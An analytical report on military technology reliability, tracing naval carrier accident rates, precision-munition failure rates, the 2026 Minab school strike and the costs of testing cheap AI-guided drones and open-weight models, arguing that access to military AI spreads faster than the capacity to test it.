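Suppose a pilot flies 200 hours a year for ten years. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of at least one in *h* hours is 1 − *e*^(−*rh*). At the 1954 rate of at least 50 accidents per 100,000 hours, *rh* is at least 1 over the pilot's 2,000 hours, so the chance is at least 63%. At today's rate, *rh* is 0.02 and the chance is about 2%. In 1954 the chance was higher for pilots of carrier jets, whose accident rate was much higher than that of naval aviation as a whole.

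The navy had accepted much of this risk deliberately. It feared that fast Soviet bombers would leave its carriers defenceless, and it was competing with the new US Air Force for the mission of delivering nuclear weapons. It placed contracts with several manufacturers so that at least one design would work, and ordered mass production of some models before their flight tests were complete. Twenty-two types of navy fighter first flew between 1945 and 1959, compared with five in the next 46 years. Some of the 22, such as the F7U Cutlass, disappointed and soon left service. Of the 1,261 F-8 Crusaders built, 1,106 had been in accidents by the time the navy retired the type.

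A shortage of money or engineers does not explain this record. Rubel attributes most accidents to aircrew errors, often made worse by aircraft that were hard to fly, and blames the navy's culture for much of the delay in reducing them. Naval aviators saw themselves as daredevils. They had learned to fly by instinct and from their instructors' advice, with few standard procedures, which was tolerable when aircraft were simple and all behaved in much the same way. When jets arrived, senior pilots often had more trouble than beginners because they had more habits to unlearn. The Air Force set up a flight safety directorate of 525 people, while the navy's first safety agency had 25. Many naval aviators were also reluctant to copy anything from a rival service.

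In 1953 Captain James Flatley wrote a critical report on safety that pushed the navy to change. The navy created training squadrons that taught new pilots the particular aircraft they would fly, trained safety officers, investigated accidents more thoroughly and published a magazine about accidents and near misses. Aviators resisted for years, and in 1961 a navy magazine was still reassuring them that standard procedures would not ruin their judgement in an emergency. Aircraft also improved over the same decades, so it is unclear how much of the fall in the accident rate came from training. The navy could manage its accident problem only because it counted accidents and flight hours and so knew how serious the problem was.

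### Navies with one or two carriers

The Soviet Union had the industry to build carriers, but its leaders long preferred submarines and missiles. The four Kiev-class carriers, which entered service from 1975, operated vertical take-off jets with short range and small payloads. Admiral Kuznetsov, the first Soviet carrier able to operate conventional fighters, entered service as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Its unfinished sister ship, Varyag, ended up in Ukraine, and workers scrapped a larger successor before it was complete.

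Admiral Kuznetsov has been Russia's only carrier ever since. While deployed off Syria in 2016, it lost two fighters within about three weeks after trouble with the wires that stop landing aircraft, and Russia moved part of its air group ashore. During a refit in 2018, the floating dock sank beneath the ship and a crane fell on the deck, and in 2019 a fire on board killed two people. In 2025 the Russian newspaper Izvestia reported that officials were considering whether to finish the repairs. Russia has long been a naval power and is not poor by world standards, but with only one carrier, its navy stops practising carrier operations whenever that ship is in dock.

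China bought Varyag in 1998 and took 14 years to bring it into service as Liaoning. At first the navy used it mainly for training and experiment, and did not declare it ready for combat until 2016. That year a Chinese pilot died while practising carrier landings on a runway ashore. China's first home-built carrier followed in 2019 and its first with catapults, Fujian, in 2025. China adopted carriers slowly, and the delay seems to have been useful, because it used the time to build up crews and pilots before it had to rely on them in a war. Outsiders cannot tell whether its carrier aviation is now as safe as the American kind, since China does not publish accident rates.

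Thailand acquired its only carrier, Chakri Naruebet, from a Spanish yard in 1997. A financial crisis cut the navy's budget that year, the ship spent little time at sea, and its second-hand Harrier jets were soon mostly unable to fly. The navy retired the jets in 2006 and has since used the ship mainly with helicopters and for disaster relief. Brazil bought its second carrier from France when the ship was nearly forty years old. The carrier never stayed in service for long despite frequent, expensive refits, perhaps largely because of its age, and Brazil replaced it in 2018 with a former British helicopter carrier. Erhart cautions against dismissing purchases like Thailand's as vanity, because governments also made them as part of wider military and diplomatic plans.

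Accident counts can make such navies look safer than they are, because a carrier in harbour loses no aircraft. Suppose a small navy flies 2,000 hours a year from its carrier and has no accident in three years. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its accident rate is 3 divided by 6,000 hours, or 50 per 100,000. That record would rule out the American rate of 1954, which was well above 50, but not a rate of 40, which is at least forty times the present American one. To show that it had matched the present American rate of one per 100,000, the navy would need 300,000 hours without an accident, or 150 years of flying. It could shorten this by using evidence and procedures from a larger operator of the same aircraft, but its own crews and maintenance would remain untested.

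### From ships to software

In all these cases, a navy could buy a ship but needed sustained practice to make it reliable. Brazil received a dreadnought less than three years after construction began, but its navy could not keep one dependable in the following decade. The US Navy could buy jets in quantity from the 1940s but did not fly them as safely as the US Air Force until the 1980s. Being late or poor made practice harder, but it did not determine whether a navy kept its trained men or limited the propellant in its turrets.

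A navy must train each new crew, but a developer who fixes a fault in a recognition model can send the fix to every drone at once. Small states could therefore buy some of a larger army's experience along with its software, provided they fight in similar conditions. Copying software also spreads its faults, though, and frequent retraining can make users' experience out of date. The early navy jets are a closer parallel to this than the battleships, because 22 new fighters first flew in about fifteen years and crews kept losing the benefit of what they had learned.

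Horowitz also warns against treating AI as a single weapon, comparing it instead to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which other technologies build on. A state either had a dreadnought or did not, but an army may have years of experience with AI for planning repairs and none with AI for choosing targets. Its experience with repairs will be a poor guide to how reliably it can use AI for targeting.

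Almost all the Americans who died in carrier accidents were the navy's own people, and their deaths gave admirals a reason to listen to Flatley. An army may have less reason to look for errors in its targeting software, because when the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, the people killed are outsiders.

Neglect is also easier to miss in software. São Paulo's boilers stopped the ship a day after it left port, so Brazil could see that its battleship did not work. A recognition model that nobody has updated for two years still starts, so its operators get no such warning.

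## Precision munitions: who acquired them and how often they failed

A precision munition is a bomb, shell or missile that corrects its course towards an aim point supplied by the attacker. The attacker needs satellites, aircraft, drones or informants to find the target. The munition must then navigate to it, usually by combining satellite signals with sensors that track its own motion, or by homing on a laser spot that a crew holds on the target. Radio or satellite links must carry the target's position to the launcher before the target moves. After the strike, someone has to assess the damage so the attacker can tell whether to fire again. A state that has bought only guided missiles can hit only stationary targets it has already located.

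Soviet theorists of the 1980s called the combination of guided weapons, wide-area sensors and automated command a reconnaissance-strike complex. In *The Evolution of Precision Strike*, Watts (2013) classes a strike as long-range if it needs such a network and short-range otherwise, whatever the distance. On the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, an F-117 stealth aircraft hit a telephone exchange in Baghdad with one laser-guided bomb. Watts counts this as short-range because intelligence staff had identified the building beforehand, and the process was essentially the same as in Second World War bombing. A Reaper drone that kills a Taliban leader in Pakistan counts as long-range because its operators in Nevada depend on satellite links to track and strike a person who may move at any moment. The United States did not yet have a complete network in 1991, and its aircraft had almost no success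 against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, even when a launch had just revealed one to nearby crews.

### Why few states copied the United States

After the Gulf War's striking demonstration of the American system, realists such as Waltz would have expected other states to copy it quickly. *To compete or strategically retreat?* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2025) tested this by tracking eight capabilities in each country from 1980 to 2017: ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, bombers, fighters, submarines, satellites, surveillance and reconnaissance assets, and precision-guided munitions. These capabilities spread slowly. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) identifies three obstacles: states had to acquire several technologies at once, many of these were very expensive, and using them together took highly trained people and new doctrine.

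These obstacles explain why a state might try and fail, and the 2025 study also explains why some never tried. It found that a state's capability rises and then falls as its rivals become more capable. States with moderately capable rivals had more than twice the capability of states whose rivals were either very weak or very strong. A state with weak rivals has little reason to spend more. If its rivals are moderately capable, extra spending can help it catch up or stay ahead, which may be why some states keep investing when they already have a large lead. Even a large effort leaves a state behind a far stronger rival, so copying looks like a waste of money. Some models of technology races give a similar pattern.

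The study covers only acquisition. Its measure draws on features such as range, payload and speed, so a missile that often fails in flight may score as high as one that rarely does. Rivals also respond to each other's purchases, which makes it hard to tell who is reacting to whom.

Wealth mattered even for guided bombs alone, which are simpler to buy. *Who Gets Smart?* (Horowitz and Kahn 2022) used data from 1960 to 2017 and found that internal and external threats made states more likely to acquire these bombs, but that income per person and economic capacity also appeared fundamental. This fits Horowitz's view that threats explain which states try to adopt a weapon but not which succeed.

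### Cheap weapons for outmatched states

A state that could afford ten stealth fighters would probably lose them within days against an enemy with several hundred. The same money does more harm if it buys weapons that are expensive to stop. Mohammad Ali Jafari, who commanded Iran's Revolutionary Guards from 2007 to 2019, said Iran would rely on asymmetric methods because its enemy had better technology. Iran went on to develop the Shahed, a propeller-driven drone that flies to a set of coordinates and explodes there. Russia has fired thousands of them at Ukraine, and the Houthi movement in Yemen has used them against shipping.

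Horowitz and Schwartz use "precise mass" to mean accurate weapons cheap enough to use in large numbers. They judge that Shahed drones are financially sustainable even if only 10% or 20% succeed. If a drone costs $30,000 and one in ten gets through, each hit costs $300,000 on average, while an American air-launched cruise missile can cost up to $2 million. An outmatched state therefore has good reason to buy such weapons even if most of them fail.

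Cheap AI partly fits this pattern. Terminal guidance can make up for a jammed radio link or a position that is a few minutes old, so it partly replaces an expensive network. The attacker still needs another way to learn which valley to search and whether the strike succeeded. The weaker side's advantage may be brief, because leading powers can buy the same software, and Horowitz and Schwartz urge Washington to buy more cheap precise weapons.

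Tolerating failure is also more dangerous with such software. Most of the failures in the Shahed calculation are drones that defenders shot down, whereas a drone whose software picks the wrong vehicle still arrives and explodes.

### Watts's forecast and the war in Ukraine

Watts wrote in 2013 that long-range precision strike was still "a virtual monopoly of the U.S. military", two decades after many American observers had predicted its rapid spread. He thought other states lacked a pressing need for it and that battle networks were extremely hard to build and run in combat. Russia, for example, had the technical ability but lacked the money and a strong reason to develop it.

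He expected short-range guided weapons, which need no such network against fixed targets, to spread widely and rapidly over the next decade. At least ten countries made them, and satellite navigation was becoming available everywhere. The US Army was developing a guidance kit that screwed into the nose of an ordinary artillery shell and was meant to cost less than $3,000. At a range of 30 kilometres, half of unguided shells landed within 260 metres of the aim point, and the kit cut that distance to 30 metres.

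Russia's opening strikes on Ukraine in 2022 fitted his account of the long-range problem. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), a study for the British think tank RUSI, counts roughly 150 cruise missile strikes in the first month. Russia fired between five and nine missiles at each of several air bases, whereas the United States fired 59 at a single Syrian base in 2017. Russia aimed at targets it already knew. Data on Ukrainian air defences had to pass through Moscow to the military districts, which worked them into a 24-hour strike plan, and by then a mobile launcher could have moved.

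Cheap drones then lowered the cost of a battle network. By 2023 Russian units were pairing the Lancet, a loitering munition with a range of about 40 kilometres, with a reconnaissance drone that found the target, relayed the Lancet's signal and watched the impact so that its operator could order another strike if the first one missed. Two small aircraft and their crews were now doing what Watts had thought required a sophisticated battle network. Farther behind the front, Russia still hits mobile targets such as Patriot air defence batteries only intermittently, and relies partly on Chinese commercial surveillance.

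Watts was therefore right about short-range weapons and about the difficulty of hitting distant moving targets, but he did not foresee how cheaply an army could build a network over the first few dozen kilometres. The war created the need he had found missing in Russia. Ukraine, which ranks about 135th in the world in income per person, could produce four million drones a year by late 2024. Militant groups have also adopted drones. *One‑way attack drones* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) reports that groups aligned with Iran already use small piloted attack drones against American forces in the Middle East.

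### Failure rates of Russian and Iranian missiles

A month into the invasion of Ukraine, three American officials told Reuters that some types of Russian guided missile were failing up to 60% of the time. One of them put the failure rate for air-launched cruise missiles at between 20% and 60%, depending on the day (Stewart 2022, *U.S. assesses up to 60% failure rate for some Russian missiles*). Two experts told Reuters that a failure rate above 20% would be high. Failure could mean anything from not launching to not exploding on impact.

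The officials gave no evidence for the figures and no cause for the failures. Reuters could not verify the figures, and Russia's defence ministry has called such claims propaganda. The American government also had an interest in making Russian weapons look bad. Even if the figures are right, the missiles could still kill. One official said the failure rate was particularly high in the attack on a military base near the Polish border, which killed 35 people by Ukraine's count.

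A shortage of newer missiles may partly explain why Russia fired Kh-22 anti-ship missiles at targets on land in 2022. It had made only 56 Kh-101 cruise missiles in 2021. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans note that Russia may instead have wanted the Kh-22's heavier warhead. Either way, past trials against ships were a poor guide to the missile's reliability over a city.

Two years later a similar figure appeared for Iran, which attacked Israel on the night of 13–14 April 2024 with about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles. Mind.ua's *Half of ballistic missiles fired by Iran at Israel were malfunctioning* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report in which three American officials said that about half of the ballistic missiles failed to launch or crashed on the way. i24NEWS's *At least half of Iranian ballistic missiles failed or crashed prematurely* reports that two officials told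 ABC the share was at least half. The Journal and ABC reports may well rest on the same intelligence. A caption in The Intercept's *U.S., Not Israel, Shot Down Most Iran Drones and Missiles* (2024) extends the figure to all the weapons that Iran fired.

The American figure is also hard to reconcile with Israel's account. USIP's *Iran's Unprecedented Attack on Israel* records Israel's claim that 99% of the weapons were shot down or intercepted. If 60 of about 320 weapons failed on their own, defenders can have intercepted at most about 81%. Either the Israeli figure includes missiles that crashed unaided or the American one is too high. Both governments had a reason to prefer their own figure, since Israel's makes the defence look stronger and the American one makes the attacker look weaker.

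Iran attacked again that October, and this time outsiders could estimate how many missiles failed. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* estimates a failure rate of about 10% by two methods. The first compares the roughly 200 launches that American and Iranian officials spoke of with the roughly 180 missiles that Israeli officials reported, and the post argues that the missing 20 failed before Israeli radar could detect them. The second uses videos of 45 or 46 launches, in which researchers counted four failures.

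Neither method is precise. The official numbers are round, so the true gap could be much smaller than 20. If the launches were independent, four failures in 46 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% to 21%, still well below half. The videos do not follow each missile to the end of its engine burn, so they may miss later failures.

The most likely explanation is that Iran used many older liquid-fuelled missiles in April and relied more on newer solid-fuelled ones in October. It may also have tested more. *Half of missiles fired during Iran's attack on Israel failed en route* (Kahana, 2024) cites a Western security source who said Iran ran launch tests in August because so many missiles had failed in April. Iran was no richer in October than in April. The same state can field a poor system and a fairly good one within six months, so a forecast that gives each country a single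 reliability level will often be wrong.

### American hits on the wrong targets

Between February 1972 and February 1973 the US Air Force dropped nearly 10,500 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia. More than 5,100 were direct hits, and another 4,000 had a circular error probable of 25 feet. The remaining 1,400 or so, about 13%, did worse. In 1991 the F-117 recorded a hit rate of 80%. In the Second World War, fewer than 20% of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets. These numbers can't be compared directly with the Russian and Iranian ones, because a hit rate reflects every miss, including those caused by bad aim, while officials' failure rates for missiles may not count one that flew normally but missed its target.

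All these figures also assume that the aim point was right. On 28 February 2026 an American missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed scores of children. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. Nothing published so far suggests that the missile malfunctioned. The school stood on the same block as buildings that the Revolutionary Guards' navy used, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, and outdated American data still marked the site as military.

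Analysts noticed in 2019 that the site had changed use, but recorded this in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, according to Ifeng's *五角大楼调查人员* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed a football pitch and brightly coloured walls. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old data, for the sake of "expediency".

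Accounts differ on how far AI was to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that, according to sources, the fault lay in data that people maintained. By September, Pentagon investigators were also citing over-reliance on Palantir's Maven, which some staff at US Central Command had expected to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. The two accounts are compatible: some people failed to update the record, and others skipped a check because they believed the software was doing it. Testing how well Maven recognises vehicles would not have exposed that mistake.

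The evidence comes mostly from leaks. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September, and Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold its findings until at least 3 November. If the leaks are accurate, the US military made this error through haste and poorly connected databases, not for lack of money, since it has more to spend on testing than any other armed force.

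Recognition software can also add wrong information. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy was less than 30%. Those results predate the war with Iran and may not describe the version that Central Command used.

A more reliable weapon does not correct wrong target information, and it can make those errors deadlier. If a share *e* of missions have a wrong target and the weapon fails independently in a share *f*, then (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) of missions hit a correct target and *e*(1 − *f*) hit a wrong one. Suppose an army launches 1,000 missiles and 2% of its target records are wrong. If half the missiles fail, it hits 490 correct targets and 10 wrong ones. If only 5% fail, it hits 931 correct targets and 19 wrong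 ones. Missiles that fail may also kill people where they come down, so unreliable missiles are not necessarily safer overall.

A drone that chooses its own target is harder to assess, because the same software picks the aim point and steers towards it. If testers count every hit on the chosen object as a success, a drone that mistakes a school bus for a target and hits it will improve its score.

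## What it costs to adopt military AI and what it costs to test it

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz argued that the spread of military AI would depend on where the most useful software came from, which he could not yet tell. If armed forces could adapt commercial AI, he expected it to spread quickly, because firms in many countries would sell or imitate it and any lead would be short. If the best military AI had no civilian equivalent, or if training it took more computing power than most countries could afford, it would favour states that were already rich. Horowitz also noted that training a model takes far more hardware than running it. A state can therefore use a model it could never have trained, as long as somebody sells it or gives it away.

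### Guidance modules, language models and targeting networks

Guidance for small drones has spread the way commercial technology does. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes the TFL-1, a small onboard computer that flies a drone roughly the last 500 metres to a target the operator has chosen. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, previously sold pet cameras, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* (Velhan) cites a Le Monde report that the module costs between $50 and $100. A complete drone with the module sells for about $480, roughly the price of similar drones without it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives $300 for the guidance module, but that seems to be the price of the company's Shahed drone detector.

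CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains why prices are so low. Ukrainian firms start from free, open-source vision software, train small models on small image sets, and run them on cheap chips. Encryption slows Russian copying, but Russia can build its own version from similar parts. Steckler notes that Russian drones have carried Nvidia processors bought through grey markets. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. DroneXL (2026) reports that by July 2026 factories were fitting The Fourth Law's modules to tens of thousands of drones a month. Longer range hasn't made such drones expensive either. Amir (2026), in *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*, describes one in the $500 class that reportedly hit Russian supply lines 110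 kilometres away.

Language models fit both of Horowitz's scenarios. Few companies can afford to train a leading one, but some then publish its weights, the internal settings that training produces, so that anyone can run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days such models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Using Kimi over the internet costs half as much as using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

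An army that wants to keep its secrets will prefer to run a model on its own computers, and it can download the files for one from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) gives their size as about 1.4 terabytes even after compression. A graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory would hold about 2% of that. A defence ministry could buy enough servers, but a brigade at the front could not easily carry them. Poor states also depend on companies continuing to publish their weights. A lag of 93 days on general benchmarks doesn't show how well the model would summarize intercepted messages in a regional dialect.

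Decision-support systems are harder to copy, because the software is often commercial but the sensors and networks that supply its data are not. Steckler cites an American intelligence official who said that image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000. A state without satellites and secure links would have little data to put into such a system. Still, middle-income countries have built their own. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps 2025) describes Ukraine's Delta, which combines drone, satellite and sensor data and began under NATO sponsorship. It also describes Akashteer, an air-defence network that India deployed in 2024 before fully settling the procedures for using it.

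### Data, engineers and knowing when to doubt

Even cheap software requires organizational capital. A recognition model, for example, needs labelled data. In 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, the US Army's programme for supplying AI, said that the army's data were in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. Steckler says that the US Navy captures only a tiny share of the data its warships produce. Ukraine has less money but collects new combat footage every day, which a rich state at peace cannot simply buy. CSIS warns that recognition models need a constant supply of this footage because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys.

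Armies also need engineers close to the units. Steckler reports that fitting fast-changing software to a mixture of handmade, 3D-printed and factory-built drones takes hours. Kreps notes that Delta's developers send out updates within days, while units are fighting. Each update can change how the system behaves, so doctrine and training must change too. In 2024 an American warship captain, facing attacks by the Houthis, delayed installing an AI-based update because of doubts about using it in combat. Steckler treats this as a failure of doctrine and training. The delay may also have been good judgement, since any faults in the update could have surfaced during an attack.

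AI makes weapons easier to operate. According to CSIS, a soldier can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, while Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that a pilot flying by hand needs about three months to become minimally effective. Shorter training makes the drones much easier for militaries to adopt, but half an hour is too little time to learn when to distrust the system. Kreps cites the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 civilians. Investigators concluded that the ship's combat system had performed as designed and that the crew had misread ambiguous signals under stress.

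Kreps proposes fixed rules for acting on the software's confidence scores. High confidence might permit immediate action, while medium confidence would require human review and low confidence would require collecting more information. NATO members currently apply different thresholds. The proposal is sensible, but it works only if the scores are accurate, meaning that outputs scored at 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time in the conditions where soldiers use the software. An army can find that out only by testing.

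### Eight bottlenecks in the US military

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, studied why even the richest armed force adopts AI slowly, using autonomous drones as the case. The study draws on Steckler's own service and on interviews with officials, soldiers, companies and academics, so it is better evidence of how the obstacles work than of how much delay each one causes. Steckler groups the obstacles into eight kinds and considers how a total war against an equal opponent would affect them.

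| Bottleneck | Steckler's example | Would a total war remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object detectors that fit on small devices perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | Partly, since money may not solve the hardest ones |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones until 2025 | Yes, after early resistance |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator, a Pentagon programme, promised thousands of drones by August 2025 and delivered hundreds | Largely |
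| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Yes, among the first |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Only in part |
| Testing and evaluation | A helicopter drone flew a year after its 2012 contract, but the Navy cleared it for operations only in 2019 | Partly, down to some minimum |
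| Integration | Replicator's drones reached units without new doctrine | Only in part |
| Oversight | Pilots waited from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire, depending on the war | Partly, since commanders would still approve the use of force |

An army can use a system for years without learning that it works badly, as happened with the Shadow. The drone took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apaches could handle, and some units left it behind when they deployed. But the Army rewarded officers who persisted and reported success. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to pairing the two aircraft, and in 2024 it was still publishing praise for the idea months after announcing the programme's end. Junior officers knew the Shadow was failing but had few ways to tell their superiors.

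Several of these obstacles come from size and long success, so a small army at war may escape them. It has no old surveillance drone that a legislature wants to protect, and few senior officers who built their careers on expensive aircraft. Money and industry still limit it, and a government can't produce batteries or train mechanics just by issuing an order. It can shorten trials that way in a day, so testing is easy to cut when the government is in a hurry. Ukraine reduced its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks.

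Steckler expects a minimum of testing to survive even in a total war, because no commander will accept equipment that puts friendly troops at too much risk. That minimum would protect only the army's own soldiers, and the B-29 bomber gives some reason to doubt that armies would keep to it. The United States rushed the B-29 into production in the Second World War before testing was complete, and lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

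### Why testing stays expensive

Steckler cites a RAND report that put testing at 15% of development costs for guided weapons and 21% for fixed-wing aircraft. The other development costs in those programmes were also high. At 15%, a guided weapon that costs $100 million to develop would need $15 million for tests. If cheap commercial software and parts cut the other $85 million by nine-tenths and the tests still cost $15 million, testing becomes 64% of a $23.5 million total. A government may find that share hard to accept, even though it has saved $76.5 million overall.

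The price of software falls because a developer can copy it for almost nothing, but tests are harder to copy. They require a range with realistic vehicles, jammers and room to crash, and Steckler writes that most American training areas cannot currently support routine drone flying of this kind. Many trials must take place at night, in smoke or in winter, which limits how quickly an army can finish them. Better software can also take longer and cost more to test, because ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials without a failure.

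Testers also need a red team, a group that tries to make the system fail as an enemy would. American marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Russia and Ukraine use inflatable decoys, smokescreens and heat-masking cloaks, and China is reportedly training soldiers to exploit weaknesses in enemy AI. Opponents keep inventing new tricks, so a red team's findings soon go out of date, and the team needs skilled people for as long as the system is in service.

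Independent evaluators are probably the scarcest of these resources. In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue that governments depend on private experts for military AI and that controlling those experts more strictly means losing some of their competence. They developed the argument from the American case and expect it to apply to other advanced democracies with military ambitions. If a poorer state has only a few dozen engineers who understand learned software, nearly all of them will be building it. The state must then either take developers away from that work to staff a test office or let companies judge their own products.

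Testers must repeat much of this work after each update. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in research on self-driving cars, where fixing one fault often creates another. When developers trained cars on crash data, the cars' evasive manoeuvres were so violent that they caused more crashes. The American THAAD missile-defence system, which entered service in 2008 after years of failed tests, was still failing some tests after software upgrades as late as 2020. Testers who check only the intended fix would miss such failures. Cheap software that is updated often therefore needs more testing over its lifetime than software that never changes.

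### A $480 drone and 1,200 flights

The Fourth Law's own drone, the Lupynis-10, costs $480 in its daylight version with the TFL-1. The version with a thermal camera for night use costs 48,000 hryvnias, or about $1,120 at the same exchange rate, according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. Suppose a ministry wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the drone strikes the wrong object in fewer than 1% of attacks. A wrong object might be a civilian car that passes close to the chosen truck. A miss into an empty field would not count, so a drone that misses one time in five could still pass.

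By the rule of three, the ministry needs 300 flights without such an error in each set of conditions. If it tests by day and by night, each with and without jamming, it needs 1,200 flights.

| What the trials cover | Flights | Cost if each flight uses up a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight, no jamming | 300 | $144,000 |
| Day and night, with and without jamming | 1,200 | $960,000 |
| All 72 combinations of terrain, light, jamming and target from the earlier example | 21,600 | At least $10.4 million |

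The drones for the four-condition test cost about $960,000, as much as 13,700 guidance modules at DroneXL's figure of $70 each. An army buying 1,000 drones, half of each version, would pay less than that, $800,000. If it repeated the full test every month for a new software version, it would spend about $11.5 million a year on drones, plus the cost of ranges, target vehicles and wages. A crew that recorded 20 flights a day would need 60 days for each test, while Ukraine can approve a new drone in two weeks.

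There is much less public evidence about the TFL-1. Velhan reports that the first ten trial launches all hit their targets, which rules out only failure rates above about 26% at 95% confidence. Another brigade then reported that roughly half of its first 20 strikes succeeded. If the true success rate had been one half in both cases, the chance of ten hits in ten launches would have been about one in a thousand. The conditions, the crews or the definition of success probably differed, but the reports don't include enough detail to tell which.

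Larger claims have the same weakness. The Fourth Law says its module multiplies successful missions by two to four, but DroneXL points out that this figure comes from the manufacturer, not from independent tests. CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. It added that precision was not very high and that Ukrainian forces expected hits within a "reasonable radius". That may be acceptable when attacking a lone truck in a field, but in a town a hit within that radius could kill bystanders. None of these figures measures how often drones hit the wrong target.

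### Can poor states test cheaply?

The prices in this example also support the objection that a shortage of money is a poor excuse for not testing small drones. The $960,000 bill is less than the cost of ten Switchblade loitering munitions, which Steckler prices at roughly $100,000 each, and almost any government could pay it. Testers could cut it further by flying the drone into a net without a warhead and reusing it. The objection is weaker for expensive missiles, and a government that can pay for tests may still lack a range or an evaluator who can stop the purchase.

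Simulation could reduce the number of flights. Replaying recorded video through a guidance module costs very little, and a computer can work through thousands of scenes overnight. But the recordings must come from the conditions that matter, and someone must label them. The test must also run on the drone's own chip, because models that fit on small devices differ from laboratory models. Recorded video also doesn't change in response to the drone's steering. In a real attack it would, and a small early error can bring a different object into the frame. A full simulator can reproduce this, but only real flights can show whether the simulator is right.

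The most serious part of the objection is combat feedback, which Ukraine has used to improve cheap systems faster than any peacetime programme could. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Steckler accepts that field testing by users may be enough for cheap systems with narrow tasks, but not for platforms that carry out complex operations. Field testing is reasonable for a drone that fails by missing, because the operator sees the miss, loses a few hundred dollars and tells the manufacturer.

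Users mostly record what they need to know. Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) reports combat-unit statistics that attribute savings of more than 30% in ground robots to an AI module. A unit can easily count the robots that come back. DroneXL explains that Ukraine also gives units points for confirmed strikes, which they can spend on more drones. This produces a large record of successes. A unit gains nothing from reporting that its drone hit a farmer's van, and it may not know about the hit if the radio link has failed. Ukraine may hold much better data than it publishes, but awarding points for confirmed hits would not be enough to produce that data.

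Combat feedback also arrives only after fielding, so the first units to use a new version, and the people near their targets, are its test subjects. This feedback helps only armies that are fighting. A poor state at peace can buy a guidance module or download a leading open language model that trails the best closed ones by about three months, but it has no steady supply of combat footage and no front line where it can discover faults.

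Access to AI therefore seems to be spreading faster than the capacity to test it. Prices, production figures and Raschka's lag in days document the spread of access. Nobody publishes a comparable count of test ranges, red teams or independent evaluators by country, so the slower growth of testing is an inference from how the work is done. That inference would be wrong if armies began sharing test results for common software as readily as companies share the software itself, at least among armies that fight in similar conditions.

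## When a state gains by fielding a system before it is tested

Even a state with money, test ranges and skilled evaluators may field software early, because a rival could use the months that testing takes to get ahead. Political scientists and economists study this choice with race models, which are simplified mathematical models of competitors who can trade safety for speed. These models show when cutting corners benefits a state, which helps in judging whether states that are behind are likely to do it first. They don't measure how often states do it.

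### Waiting, deploying and catching up

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states competing to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each gains knowledge over time, partly by luck, so the state that starts behind may catch up. In each period, a state either waits or deploys one of the versions its knowledge allows. A more capable version improves its odds of winning but raises the danger of a shared disaster, such as an accidental escalation. A state that waits may learn to use the same version more safely, but it gives its rival a chance to win first.

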